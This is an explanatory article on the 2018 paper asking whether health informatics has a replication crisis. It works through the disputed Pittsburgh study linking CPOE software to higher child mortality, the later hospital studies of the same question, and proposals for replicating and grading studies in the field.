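# Does health informatics have a replication crisis? The 2018 paper by Enrico Coiera and colleagues

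## Background: a hospital software study that was never directly repeated (2005 to 2017)

Health informatics is the study and design of information technology used in health care, such as electronic patient records and the software doctors use to order drugs. In *Does health informatics have a replication crisis?*, Coiera, Ammenwerth and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers in this field rarely repeat one another's studies and too readily attribute conflicting results to local circumstances. The paper, published in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, is a narrative review, so it does not estimate how many results would fail to replicate. Its main example is a dispute that began in 2005, when doctors at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh reported that the death rate among some of their patients had more than doubled after the hospital installed new ordering software.

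Doctors use this kind of software, called computerized physician order entry (CPOE), to order drugs, tests and treatments that they would otherwise write on paper or call out to a nurse. It often comes with a clinical decision support system (CDSS), which gives clinicians advice or alerts about a particular patient. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011), for instance, describes a Saudi intensive care unit where pop-up boxes warned prescribers of allergies, doubtful doses and interactions between drugs.

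The case for CPOE rested on medication errors. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that left out studies of children, found that these errors were a little under half as frequent with CPOE as with paper orders. Governments and employers pushed hospitals to buy CPOE systems. *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients* (2013), by Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues, cites the 1999 Institute of Medicine report that blamed medical errors for 44,000 to 98,000 American deaths a year, and notes that Congress set aside roughly $17 billion in 2009 to encourage electronic records. Fewer medication errors should lead to fewer deaths, but only a handful of hospitals had checked whether CPOE had that effect.

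### Why other fields had begun to worry

A replication study repeats an earlier study to test whether its result holds. The narrowest form, computational reproduction, reruns the original analysis on the original data. This can reveal coding errors, but not whether new patients would produce the same result. To find that out, researchers have to run the study again, and they also have to consider replication fidelity, which is how closely the new methods and intervention match the old ones. The match is never perfect in a hospital, because patients, staff, workflow and existing computer systems differ from place to place. A change in the result caused by these differences is called a context effect.

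By the 2010s psychologists and laboratory biologists had found that many published results did not hold up when the studies were repeated. Coiera and colleagues list the commonly cited causes, including small samples, statistical mistakes, selective reporting and journals' preference for new and positive findings. Suppose twenty teams each test a useless treatment. At the conventional threshold for statistical significance, on average one of them will get a positive result by chance. If that team publishes and the other nineteen do not, readers see one success and no failures. Small samples make this worse, because only a large apparent effect can reach significance in a small study. Published effects therefore tend to be too large.

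The best-known check came from psychology, where a large international collaboration repeated 100 published experiments and reproduced the original result in about 40% of cases. Many of the repeats produced weaker evidence than the originals, even though the original authors had supplied materials. Some psychologists disputed what the project showed, and when a repeat fails, the repeat itself can be the faulty study. Health informatics had no comparable estimate. It also had fewer controlled experiments, because its researchers often compare a hospital before and after it installs a system, as the Pittsburgh doctors did.

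### The Pittsburgh study

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system from the Cerner Corporation in October 2002, rolling it out across the whole hospital in six days. Staff had already reported a fall in harm from drugs after the change, according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006). In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues tested whether deaths had fallen too. They reviewed the records of every child transferred in from another hospital over 18 months, 13 before the software was introduced and 5 after. The 1,942 children had a median age of nine months, according to Carr and First's *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (2014), and more than half needed intensive care.

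Before the rollout, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 afterward (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

The usual way to compare two such groups is the odds ratio. The odds of death are deaths divided by survivors, and the ratio of the later odds to the earlier ones is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{36/512}{39/1355} \approx 2.4$$

with a 95% interval of

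$$\exp\left(\ln 2.44 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{36}+\tfrac{1}{512}+\tfrac{1}{39}+\tfrac{1}{1355}}\right) \approx 1.5 \text{ to } 3.9$$

The counts are consistent with anything from a 50% rise in a child's odds of dying to a near-quadrupling. If the odds had not changed, a gap this wide would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

The interval can rule out only luck of that simple kind, though. It assumes that the two groups differed only in the software, so it doesn't account for a harsh winter, a sicker run of transfers or some other change on the wards. To address part of this, Han and colleagues adjusted for other predictors of death and got a larger odds ratio, 3.28 (1.94 to 5.55). The increase does not prove that the later children arrived healthier, because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when a model includes strong predictors of death, even if the two groups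 are equally sick. Because the five months after the rollout ran from autumn into March, they also compared matched five-month periods and still found the rise. That comparison accounts for the usual effects of winter, but not for one unusually bad winter. They wrote, as The Hospitalist reports, that their design "precludes any statements regarding cause and effect".

Two other published figures do not match the study's raw counts. One is an odds ratio of 3.71, which Carr and First give and Al-Dorzi and colleagues print beside the raw percentages. The other is in a 2006 letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented*, which gives the number of earlier deaths as 30 instead of 39. This is a misprint, because the letter's own percentage, 2.8%, matches only 39. Using 30 gives a crude odds ratio of about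 3.2, which is close to the adjusted figure only by coincidence.

The letter's main argument is stronger than its arithmetic. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that the hospital had changed several things at once. It had moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. Doctors could no longer send orders for a child still on the way, because the system accepted them only after the child had arrived and registered. Doctors and nurses also spent less of the ordering process together.

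The delays added up, and minutes matter when a child is in shock. Joseph Carcillo, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that an order that took seconds by hand could take 10 to 20 clicks. Doctors could not add an order while a pharmacist had the patient's orders open. Nurses who had previously prepared urgent drugs from a machine near the bedside now had to wait for the order to pass through the computer. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a review, reported that staff had trained three months before the system went live.

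This evidence makes a real rise in deaths plausible, but it does not show that the delays caused any deaths, because nobody traced individual deaths to late orders. It also does not separate the effects of the software from the effects of how the hospital introduced it.

### What other hospitals found

The report alarmed hospitals that were about to install the same kind of system, and several groups then measured deaths at their own hospitals. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues studied a pediatric intensive care unit in Seattle (*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, 2006). Christopher Longhurst and colleagues published results from Stanford's children's hospital in 2010. Al-Dorzi and colleagues studied an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh, and Brunette and colleagues studied an emergency department in Minneapolis.

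| Study | Patients | Software | Rollout | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | Cerner | Whole hospital in six days | 2.80%, then 6.57% |
| Del Beccaro and colleagues, Seattle | 2,533 children in intensive care, 284 of them transfers | Cerner | Redesigned after talks with Pittsburgh | 4.22%, then 3.46% |
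| Longhurst and colleagues, Stanford | About 97,500 discharges from a children's hospital | Cerner, heavily customized | Whole hospital at once, after 18 months of planning | Adjusted monthly rate down 20% |
| Al-Dorzi and colleagues, Riyadh | 2,536 intensive care patients aged 12 and over | Misys | One unit, after a year of preparation | 23.4%, then 20.8% |
| Brunette and colleagues, Minneapolis | 5,943 critically ill emergency patients | Epic | Emergency and inpatient areas on the same day | 10.32%, then 10.31% |

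Seattle is the closest match to Pittsburgh. It had the same software and similar patients, 284 transferred children, though they were sicker on average because all of them went to intensive care. Their mortality fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. Those percentages fit only one pair of counts, 12 deaths among 125 children before installation and 10 among 159 after, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.6 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.5. The counts are small, but they are still evidence against the idea that this software more than doubles the odds of death wherever a hospital installs it.

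The Seattle results are much weaker evidence about what happened in Pittsburgh. Before Seattle's system went live, leaders of the two hospitals met to discuss what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. Seattle then used standardized order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common situations) to cut time at the keyboard, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. These changes removed the features that the Pittsburgh doctors suspected, so Seattle should have seen no rise whether those features caused the Pittsburgh rise or it was a fluke.

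Stanford learned from the same history. Longhurst told Today's Hospitalist, in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), that his team ran the new system alongside the paper one before launch to test whether it could handle real work. For the first six months, they kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper because the software could not register those babies fast enough. Children transferred to Pittsburgh had faced nearly the same delay. Stanford also switched the whole hospital over at once, so the speed of the rollout alone is unlikely to explain Pittsburgh's trouble.

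It is unclear how much of Stanford's 20% fall in mortality was due to CPOE. Al-Dorzi and colleagues quote its 95% interval as 0.8% to 40%, which only just excludes no effect. In Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst calls the result a correlation and lists other changes the hospital had made in the same period, including new intensive care staffing and rapid response teams. Anyone who rejects the Pittsburgh result because too much else changed at once should apply the same standard to Stanford's.

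The two studies of mostly adult patients differed more from the original. In Riyadh the adjusted odds ratio for death in intensive care was 0.98 (0.7 to 1.3) over the full period. But any problem in Pittsburgh would have been worst at the start and among children, and Riyadh had little data on either. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.4 to 3.2) for the first month alone and 0.78 (0.1 to 4.1) for the 129 patients aged 12 to 17. Both intervals are wide enough to include a threefold rise in the odds of death.

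The Minneapolis study had a larger sample than the Pittsburgh study, but the two hospitals shared a fault. At first, doctors could not enter orders until the patient was in the room, which delayed them by three to five minutes. The delay probably mattered less in Minneapolis, because most of the drugs were already in the room and nurses could act on a spoken order when a life was in immediate danger. Deaths did not change after the software was introduced, but the share of patients who went straight home from the hospital fell from 66.8% to 64.3%. Brunette and colleagues read this as a possible sign of worse recovery, although they did not directly measure how well patients were functioning.

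Later, larger studies pointed toward benefit. In *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay*, Lyons, Sward and colleagues (2016) studied 104,153 admissions at one academic medical center and linked CPOE with lower mortality. In *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry (CPOE) and clinical decision support*, Prgomet, Li and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of intensive care units that had moved from paper to commercial systems, and found 12% lower mortality. These results make it hard to maintain that CPOE is generally dangerous, but it could still cause serious harm in one hospital while showing an average benefit across many.

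### Contradictory or not comparable?

Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven CPOE experts in the United States and Europe on the conflicting results from Pittsburgh and Seattle. They concluded that the two studies were "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable", because the study designs and the rollouts differed so much. They argued that the effects of such software often depend more on the organization around it than on the particular technology. They warned against general scepticism based on one bad result and against optimism based on a few good ones. Elske Ammenwerth, who led the commentary, later co-authored the 2018 paper, which examines this way of reconciling results much more closely.

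The commentary is sensible advice for a hospital about to buy a system, but its reading of the evidence has a gap. The experts took the two studies to demonstrate the range of outcomes that CPOE can produce, which follows only if both results are true. If the studies really are almost non-comparable, the Seattle result can neither refute nor confirm the Pittsburgh one.

In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst said that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all fell in the first three months after the launch. This timing doesn't show what caused them. Staff may have struggled with an unfamiliar system and then got used to it, or the hospital may have had a run of bad luck, which tends not to last.

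A direct replication would have needed the same software, similar children and the same six-day rollout, including its faults. Pittsburgh could not repeat its first launch. Other hospitals had read the paper, and an ethics committee would have been unlikely to approve deliberately copying a launch that might have killed children. So each later hospital changed the conditions, for good reasons, and nobody established whether Han and colleagues' result was wrong or applied only to that rollout.

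## The 2018 argument: local context or a flawed study?

Coiera and colleagues saw the CPOE dispute as an example of a habit across health informatics. They argued that context had become a "mantra" for explaining conflicting results, and that researchers much less often considered that the first study may have been wrong.

The narrative review by Coiera and colleagues cannot show how often this happens, and they wrote that nobody had yet assessed how many informatics studies were replications. So they answered the question in their title cautiously, saying that health informatics is "unlikely to be immune" to the problems found in other fields.

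People use the phrase "replication crisis" to mean either that repeated studies give different results, as in psychology, or that researchers hardly repeat studies at all. Coiera and colleagues had evidence only for the second problem, and it was indirect. Systematic reviews kept reporting that informatics studies differed too much in methods, settings and software for easy comparison, which would be odd if direct repeats were common. They suspected that many results would fail to replicate, based on analogy with other fields and on the nature of their own, where randomized trials are not the norm and the few that exist rarely repeat earlier ones.

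### From local adaptation to results nobody can refute

Coiera and colleagues argue that a hospital installing a software system has to make it work with the systems it already has, so a second hospital never tests quite the same thing as the first. Replication fidelity falls further if the second hospital buys a rival product with similar functions, installs it alongside different components or trains its staff differently. The lower the fidelity, the less a conflicting result counts against the original study.

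*Adapting interventions to new contexts*, a guidance document on moving health programs between settings, warns that failures people attribute to context may come from a less obvious loss of fidelity, in which a team copies only the surface features of a program without understanding how it worked. For example, a hospital could install the same ordering screens as another but miss the informal phone calls that had kept urgent orders moving.

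Differences between settings change the result directly. They also force each hospital to customize the software, which limits how faithfully anyone can repeat a study.

According to Coiera and colleagues, researchers in implementation science, the study of how to get proven practices into routine care, generally hold that context effects are strong enough to change the outcome every time someone repeats an intervention in a new place. If so, a different result is to be expected and never counts against the original study. Each result then applies only to the place where the experiment was done, so nobody can refute it or learn a general principle from it.

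Coiera and colleagues reject this conclusion because a field that accepted it could not tell a robust result from an aberrant one. That consequence would be ruinous, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. A better reason to reject the conclusion is that it doesn't follow. Even if results vary with the setting, some of the variation can come from error. The true effect in Seattle may differ from the true effect in Pittsburgh, and the Pittsburgh study may also be wrong. Researchers therefore need a way to separate context from error, which Coiera and colleagues call a foundational challenge for the field.

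*Explaining the mixed findings of a randomised controlled trial of telehealth* uses local context to explain why SUPPORT-HF2, a trial of remote support for people with heart failure, found no clear benefit. Researchers who studied the trial's sites concluded that places with good community care had mostly recruited patients with little to gain, and that the trial had therefore not shown the intervention to be ineffective. This explanation is plausible and may well be right, but they offered it after they knew the result, and similar reasoning could explain away disappointing results for almost any technology. It would carry more weight if researchers predicted a benefit at sites with little specialist care and a new trial then found one.

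The evidence for the context view is also thinner than Coiera and colleagues suggest when they call it "agreed wisdom". Their source is *A critical synthesis of literature on the promoting action on research implementation* (Helfrich, Damschroder and colleagues, 2010), which reviewed 24 articles about a single framework. According to that framework, the success of a new practice depends on the evidence for it, the setting and the help that staff receive. None of the studies had used the framework in advance to design a rollout, and they generally gave little detail on how they measured its elements. The review is useful for understanding how researchers apply the idea of context, but it does not estimate how much results differ between hospitals.

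### Five ways to repeat a study

Ecologists have a similar problem, since no two bird populations or forests are alike. Coiera and colleagues took their scheme of five replication designs largely from Nakagawa and Parker's *Replicating research in ecology and evolution* (2015) and added examples from CPOE. The last column below gives Nakagawa and Parker's ratings of how well each design tests whether the original finding is valid. They rated the designs for ecology, where a quasi-replication usually means studying another species.

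| Design | What changes | CPOE example | Test of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, or close | As little as possible | A second laboratory repeats a usability study with the same system and protocol | Excellent |
| Partial | Small details of method or intervention | A similar hospital installs the same system in the same way, with comparable patients and staff | Good |
| Conceptual | Everything except the hypothesis | A trial with another system, rollout, setting and patients tests whether all CPOE raises mortality | Poor |
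| Partial quasi-replication | One element, on purpose | A comparable hospital installs the same system with a different rollout | Poor |
| Conceptual quasi-replication | The question itself widens | Researchers test whether electronic health records also affect mortality | Poor |

By these definitions, the Seattle study is close to a clear example of a partial quasi-replication, because it involved the same Cerner software and similar children but a deliberately different rollout. The Riyadh and Minneapolis studies, with other products and mostly adult patients, are nearer to conceptual replications. They are good evidence against the claim that all CPOE raises mortality, since one harmless system is enough to disprove it. But Han and colleagues' finding was about one system in one hospital, and it could be correct however many systems elsewhere are harmless.

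Coiera and colleagues suspected that much of what is called replication in informatics is quasi-replication, and that researchers mistake it for a test of the original result. The mistake is easy to make because every design involves a trade-off. A close copy of a study is a strong test of the earlier finding but shows little about whether it holds elsewhere. A loose copy can show that an idea holds more widely, but if it fails, there are too many possible explanations.

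Close and loose replications can each mislead on their own. Researchers could confirm a result several times under one protocol without noticing that it depends on that protocol. They could also build a general theory from loosely related studies that no one has checked. Nakagawa and Parker therefore recommend starting with close replications and loosening the design later. They add that loose replications give researchers more freedom to choose which data to analyze and report, so a large collection of them may share a bias toward positive findings.

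In Nakagawa and Parker's own field, earlier work had suggested that red leg rings made male zebra finches court more and put on weight. Four close replications found no such effect. The birds' breeding history and rearing differed slightly each time, so a defender of the original finding could have blamed context, but after four failures Nakagawa and Parker thought it reasonable to discount the claim.

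They also proposed that when a single replication fails, the idea that both studies were right in their own contexts is no more plausible than the idea that one of them was wrong. This is a sensible default for caged finches. It is less obviously right for Seattle, where the staff had changed the rollout on purpose, so a difference in context should be considered more likely than not to be the explanation, even before anyone looks at the results.

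### Why two hospitals cannot settle the question

A simple equation makes the difficulty more precise. It is an illustration and does not come from the 2018 paper. Suppose that the result researchers report from hospital $i$ is

$$y_i = \mu + c_i + b_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the general effect of the software, averaged over all the hospitals that might install it. The context effect $c_i$ is the amount by which the true effect at this hospital differs from that average. The bias $b_i$ is any systematic error in the study, such as a sicker group of patients after the rollout, and $e_i$ is chance. Subtracting one hospital's result from another's removes the general effect:

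$$y_1 - y_2 = (c_1 - c_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

The sample sizes indicate how large the effect of chance is likely to be. The two results alone can't separate the effects of context and bias, because a larger effect of one can offset a smaller effect of the other.

The unadjusted results for transferred children in the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies, converted to a logarithmic scale where an odds ratio of 1 becomes 0, are about 0.89 and −0.46. The gap is 1.35, with a standard error of about 0.50, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. That probability is somewhat too low, because Pittsburgh attracted attention for its extreme result, and extreme results are more likely than ordinary ones to be flukes. Still, chance seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. These two studies are not enough to show how much of the rest comes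 from context and how much from bias.

Many pairs of studies cannot even show whether their effects differ. Hedges and Schauer, in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, showed that a test of whether two studies found the same effect has less statistical power than either study had to find the effect. This is because the difference between two results contains the sampling error of both. If two equally large studies each have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and that effect exists at one hospital but not the other, comparing their results will detect the difference only about half the time.

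The equation also shows a weakness in the repeat that Coiera and colleagues most wanted, one with the same hospital, system and rollout. An exact repeat would hold context constant, but also much of the bias. Pittsburgh would again have moved its drug dispensing to a central pharmacy at the same time as the rollout, and the researchers would again have compared the months before with the months after. A second rise in deaths would have made a fluke or an unusually bad winter a much less likely explanation, but it would not have shown that the software was to blame.

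*A Causal Replication Framework for Designing and Assessing Replication Efforts* makes this objection more generally, arguing that copying a flawed method may be neither feasible nor desirable. It defines replication as a test of whether two studies produce the same causal effect, whatever procedures they use, and lists five conditions under which they should: (1) the treatment and outcome measure match; (2) the studies aim at the same effect, in the same kind of people and setting; (3) each design can isolate that effect; (4) each analysis estimates it without bias; and (5) the researchers report it correctly. The first two conditions correspond roughly to context and fidelity in the equation, and the other three to bias. When several conditions fail together, as they did across the CPOE studies, it is hard to tell why results conflict. The paper proposes planning several studies together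 and varying one condition at a time. For CPOE, a group of hospitals might install the same software in the same way and vary only the length of staff training.

A larger group of hospitals under one protocol can also reveal how much context usually matters. Their results will differ partly by chance, and the sample sizes show roughly how much. If a common protocol keeps the bias about the same everywhere, any further spread comes from context. Statisticians usually write the standard deviation of that spread as $\tau$. When the average effect is well known, about 95% of new studies should fall within

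$$\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the new study.

Suppose, again for illustration, that CPOE had no effect on deaths on average. For a study as precise as Pittsburgh's, $s$ is about 0.24. If $\tau$ were 0.2, odds ratios between roughly 0.5 and 1.8 would be unremarkable, and Pittsburgh's 2.4 would stand out. If $\tau$ were 0.5, that range would be about 0.3 to 3.0, and 2.4 would be an ordinary result for a hospital where the software was a poor fit.

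This approach has limits. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the hospitals share, so a large before-and-after study could be very precise and still wrong. That is a reason to assign hospitals or patients at random where possible. A result outside the expected range could also come from a very unusual hospital as easily as from a faulty study, but someone who attributed it to context would have to name the unusual feature and show that it affected the result.

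Some researchers doubt that the separation is worth attempting. *Designing process evaluations using case study to explore the context* argues that an intervention and its setting probably produce outcomes together, and that pulling the two apart can be difficult and unhelpful. Much of this disagreement is about the size of $\tau$. "Context" is a weak defense of a result that nobody can repeat if hospitals vary only a little, but if they vary enormously, the average effect is of little use to the next hospital. *A typology of useful evidence* similarly warns that five successful studies do not guarantee success in a sixth context, though it accepts that sampling error probably explains some of the inconsistency between studies.

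Coiera and colleagues suggested that researchers could measure important differences between settings and adjust for them statistically, as they already do for differences between patients. This adjustment needs many more hospitals than the CPOE dispute had, because five hospitals can differ in dozens of ways, and several of those differences will correlate with the death rates by chance. It also needs good descriptions of each setting, which are often missing. *Bridging clinical informatics and implementation science to improve cancer symptom management* cites a systematic review in which 61% of 236 studies of health software gave too little detail about the rollout and its context.

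### Can a hospital repeat its own rollout?

Pittsburgh could have repeated its first launch only by returning its whole staff to paper, and they would still have remembered the software. Coiera and colleagues concede that repeating a study later in the same place introduces new confounding factors. The system would have changed too. *Health information technology as a learning health system* describes how hospitals keep adding functions and fixing errors after a launch, while users may keep learning for months or years. These problems, together with the ethical objection to copying the Pittsburgh launch, make the highest-fidelity repeat of the study look impossible in practice. The partial replication in Coiera and colleagues' scheme looks impossible too, because it calls for an identical rollout at a similar hospital.

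Ecology, the field that supplied the five designs, has the same problem. In *The role of replication studies in ecology*, 90% of the ecologists surveyed agreed that redoing a study as closely as possible counts as replication, but many commented that this may be difficult or impossible in their own work.

None of this makes the original finding more likely to be true. A result that nobody can check deserves less confidence than one that has survived a check, whatever the reason it hasn't been repeated. Parts of the explanation are easier to test than the whole. The 2018 paper's example of an exact replication is a laboratory usability study, and researchers could have timed urgent orders on the Pittsburgh software in a laboratory as often as they liked. They would not have measured deaths, but they could have tested whether the delays the doctors described were real.

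### What other fields can and cannot show

The claim that health informatics is unlikely to be immune depends heavily on replication failures in other fields, and failure rates vary widely between them. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) examined studies of medical treatments that had each been cited more than 2,000 times. They counted a replication as successful if its confidence interval overlapped the original one and, where the original effect was statistically significant, the new effect was significant in the same direction. Of the 24 studies with a suitable replication, 20 replicated successfully (83%, 95% interval 64% to 93%), about twice the success rate in the large psychology project.

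Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes from an unusual sample. They began with 89 studies, mostly randomized trials of drugs for cancer or heart disease, and found no eligible replication for 65 of them. Most of the replications were meta-analyses that included the original study, although the success rate fell only to 79% when they used fully independent evidence. An 83% success rate among famous drug trials gives little reason for optimism about before-and-after studies of hospital software. But it weakens any simple inference from psychology's replication problems to the rest of medicine.

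Coiera and colleagues also discuss an older count by Ioannidis, which covered highly cited clinical research from 1990 to 2003. By comparable criteria, 59% of the studies with a replication had held up. The rate rises to 67% if only studies that tested an intervention directly are included, because several of the failures were observational studies that later randomized trials contradicted. The numbers are small, but health informatics relies heavily on comparisons without random assignment, so these failures are a better reason for concern than the general analogy with psychology.

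The 2018 paper seems to have drawn no published rebuttal. MedCity News summarized it for a trade audience without disputing anything. At least one later paper overstated the 2018 paper's claim. *The challenges of replication* credits the review with finding a lack of replication studies, but Coiera and colleagues wrote only that they "appear uncommon". *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which Coiera later co-wrote, is blunter than the 2018 paper, stating that health informatics "has no replication culture".

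Implementation science was less settled about replication than the 2018 paper implied. In *Developing a framework for replication of research in implementation science* (2014), Curran, Vachon and colleagues called replication fundamental to any scientific field, while accepting that researchers must understand how settings and staff affect results. Matthew Chinman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote in an abstract in *Proceedings of the 15th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2023) that their field had neglected replication in favor of new discoveries, and they offered ways to solve what they called a replication crisis.

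Chinman and colleagues' own case study shows how hard it is to avoid appealing to context when a result fails to replicate. They compared two studies in which the same support method, Getting To Outcomes, helped staff deliver two different prevention programs for young people. The findings about delivery replicated, but the outcomes for the young people did not, and one explanation they considered was that the programs differed in intensity. They argued that such failures can lead to broader theories that explain both the results that replicate and those that don't. A broader theory is progress if it predicts where the next program will fail, but if it only explains failures after they happen, it has the same fault that Coiera and colleagues found in the appeal to context.

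## The proposed remedies and the 2021 count of replications

The 2018 paper ends with eight proposals, each addressing a different reason why health informatics researchers seldom repeat studies or learn little when they do.

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | What Coiera and colleagues suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which results need repeating | Money is limited, and some repeats add nothing | Agreed warning signs that a result needs a check |
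| Journal space | Journals prefer new findings to confirmations of old ones | Companion journals for replications, like those that already publish study protocols |
| Fuller reporting of original studies | Nobody can copy a study from a vague description | Agreement on what a protocol must contain, and open protocols and data |
| Standards and tools for replications | Researchers mistake loose repeats for tests of the original | Guidance on choosing a design, keeping fidelity high and drawing conclusions |
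| Agreed context variables | "Context" can explain any result if nobody measures it | A common set of variables and scores for describing a study's setting |
| Better peer review | Reviewers have no formal standards and may miss gaps that would prevent a repeat | Guidelines, structured review forms and training |
| Repeat a sample of major results | Nobody knows how many findings would hold up | A project like psychology's 100 repeats |
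| Training and leadership | Hospitals want systems quickly, and careful evaluation adds delay and cost | Replication as part of evaluation courses, and senior champions for it |

The warning signs in the first proposal are a result that matters for theory or practice, an unexpected result, concerns about how the researchers ran the study, and a small effect or sample. Coiera and colleagues gave lower priority to results that others have already confirmed independently and to those that add little to existing knowledge.

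Nearly all of these signs would have flagged the Pittsburgh study, but other hospitals noticed it without a formal list. They lacked an acceptable way to repeat the launch. The signs would probably help more with results that are easy to repeat and that nobody is arguing about. Even for those results, the signs need thresholds, because researchers present most published findings as important or new.

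### Twelve replications in 4,063 publications

In *Replication studies in the clinical decision support literature*, Coiera and Tong (2021) made the first count of replications in health informatics, though only for research on clinical decision support systems (CDSS). They searched 28 informatics journals and found 4,063 CDSS publications, of which only 12 (0.3%) were replications.

Six of the 12 articles came from the Pittsburgh dispute. They retested the rise in deaths and none reproduced it, though their aim shifted over the years from checking whether the result was true to asking how widely it applied. Another four validated measurement instruments, and the last two successfully tested variants of decision support technology. Outside the Pittsburgh dispute, then, about one publication in 2,000 repeated a test of the technology itself.

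The figure depends on what counts as a replication. In 2018 Coiera and his co-authors did not accept the Pittsburgh follow-ups as direct replications. A count that includes such studies uses a broad definition, and a strict count would probably have been below 12.

Other choices may have made the rate too low. Some of the 4,063 publications probably reported no result that anyone could repeat. If only a quarter reported a repeatable result, the rate would be 1.2%. A search of informatics journals can also miss replications in medical journals. The Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford studies, for example, all appeared in *Pediatrics*. But even if Coiera and Tong had missed nine replications for every one they found, the rate would be only about 3%.

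They described three in a thousand as low even by the standards of other disciplines. That comparison is less well supported than the count. *Establishing ground truth in the traumatic brain injury literature* covers 57,210 papers, of which 550 (about 1%) matched a search for words beginning with "replica". On closer reading, only 125 (about two in a thousand of all the papers) fitted either of the review's two categories of replication. The search would have missed replications that never use the word, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, they give little reason to think that health informatics has an unusually low rate of replication.

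The 0.3% rate measures how often researchers repeat studies, not how often the original studies are wrong. Most of the famous clinical studies that Costa and colleagues examined had no eligible replication, but most of those that did were confirmed. The 12 articles can't provide a failure rate either, because all six failures concern the same finding and so count as one disputed result, regardless of how many hospitals studied it.

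### Grading how closely a replication matches

Coiera and Tong also needed a way to record how closely each replication followed the original study. Their framework, IMPISCO, compares the two studies in seven domains: investigators, method, population, intervention, setting, comparator (what the intervention is compared with, such as paper orders) and outcome. Each domain gets one of five grades: Identical, Substitutable, In-class, Augmented or Out-of-class. The grades produce a fidelity score and a heat map, a colored grid that shows where the two studies differ.

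Judging by their names, an Identical element is the same as in the original, and a Substitutable one differs but should do the same job. An In-class element is another of the same general kind, such as a rival company's ordering software. An Augmented element is the original with something added, and an Out-of-class element is a different kind of thing.

The table applies this reading to the Seattle study. The grades are an illustration and do not come from Coiera and Tong.

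| Domain | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | A team studying its own hospital | A different team studying its own hospital | Substitutable |
| Method | Deaths before and after the launch | The same design over a different period | Substitutable |
| Population | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care, about one in nine of them transfers | In-class |
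| Intervention | Cerner software with a six-day rollout | Cerner software with standardized order sets and an emergency route for drugs | Augmented |
| Setting | A whole children's hospital | A pediatric intensive care unit | In-class |
| Comparator | Ordering before the software | Ordering before the software, at Seattle | Substitutable |
| Outcome | Death | Death | Identical |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, someone who looked only at Seattle's 284 transferred children might call the population Substitutable. The intervention's grade matters most, because Seattle had changed the rollout on purpose.

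A total score can hide this. Suppose the five grades, in the order Coiera and Tong list them, are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Seattle then scores 18 out of 28. Now suppose an imaginary hospital copied the Pittsburgh rollout exactly but used it on adults. Its intervention would be graded Identical, its population Out-of-class and everything else the same as Seattle, for a total of 19. The totals are almost equal, but only the imaginary hospital would test the rollout under suspicion, so the grid is more useful than the total.

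### Measurement and reporting

Even a faithful repeat of a study can mislead if the researchers measure the outcome badly. Two hospitals that count medication errors with different, untested methods may get different results from identical software. Scott, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *A review of measurement practice in studies of clinical decision support systems*, examined 391 studies, published between 1998 and 2017, of systems that doctors used. In 280 of them (72%), they found no evidence that the measures were reliable (gave consistent results) or valid (measured what they were supposed to), or that the researchers had reused an existing instrument. In only five studies did the researchers test validity themselves.

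Some of the 72% may have measured the right thing. Scott and colleagues searched the papers for keywords and gave no credit for ordinary clinical and laboratory measures unless the paper showed attention to measurement in some other way, so a study that simply counted deaths could be included in that figure. The grading was also somewhat subjective. In a trial run on 50 studies, two raters' agreement scored 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved their differences but did not measure agreement again before dividing up the remaining studies.

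Reporting guidelines for informatics already existed in 2018. Coiera and colleagues praised one of them, STARE-HI, which sets out the minimum that an evaluation of health software should report. But guidelines only help if researchers follow them, and the evidence on another one, CONSORT-EHEALTH, is discouraging. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* examined whether studies reported uptake, meaning how much clinicians used the system. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a system failed because its advice was useless or because clinicians didn't read it. Of the eligible studies published up to 2011, when CONSORT-EHEALTH appeared, 11.9% reported uptake, compared with 13.2% of those published later.

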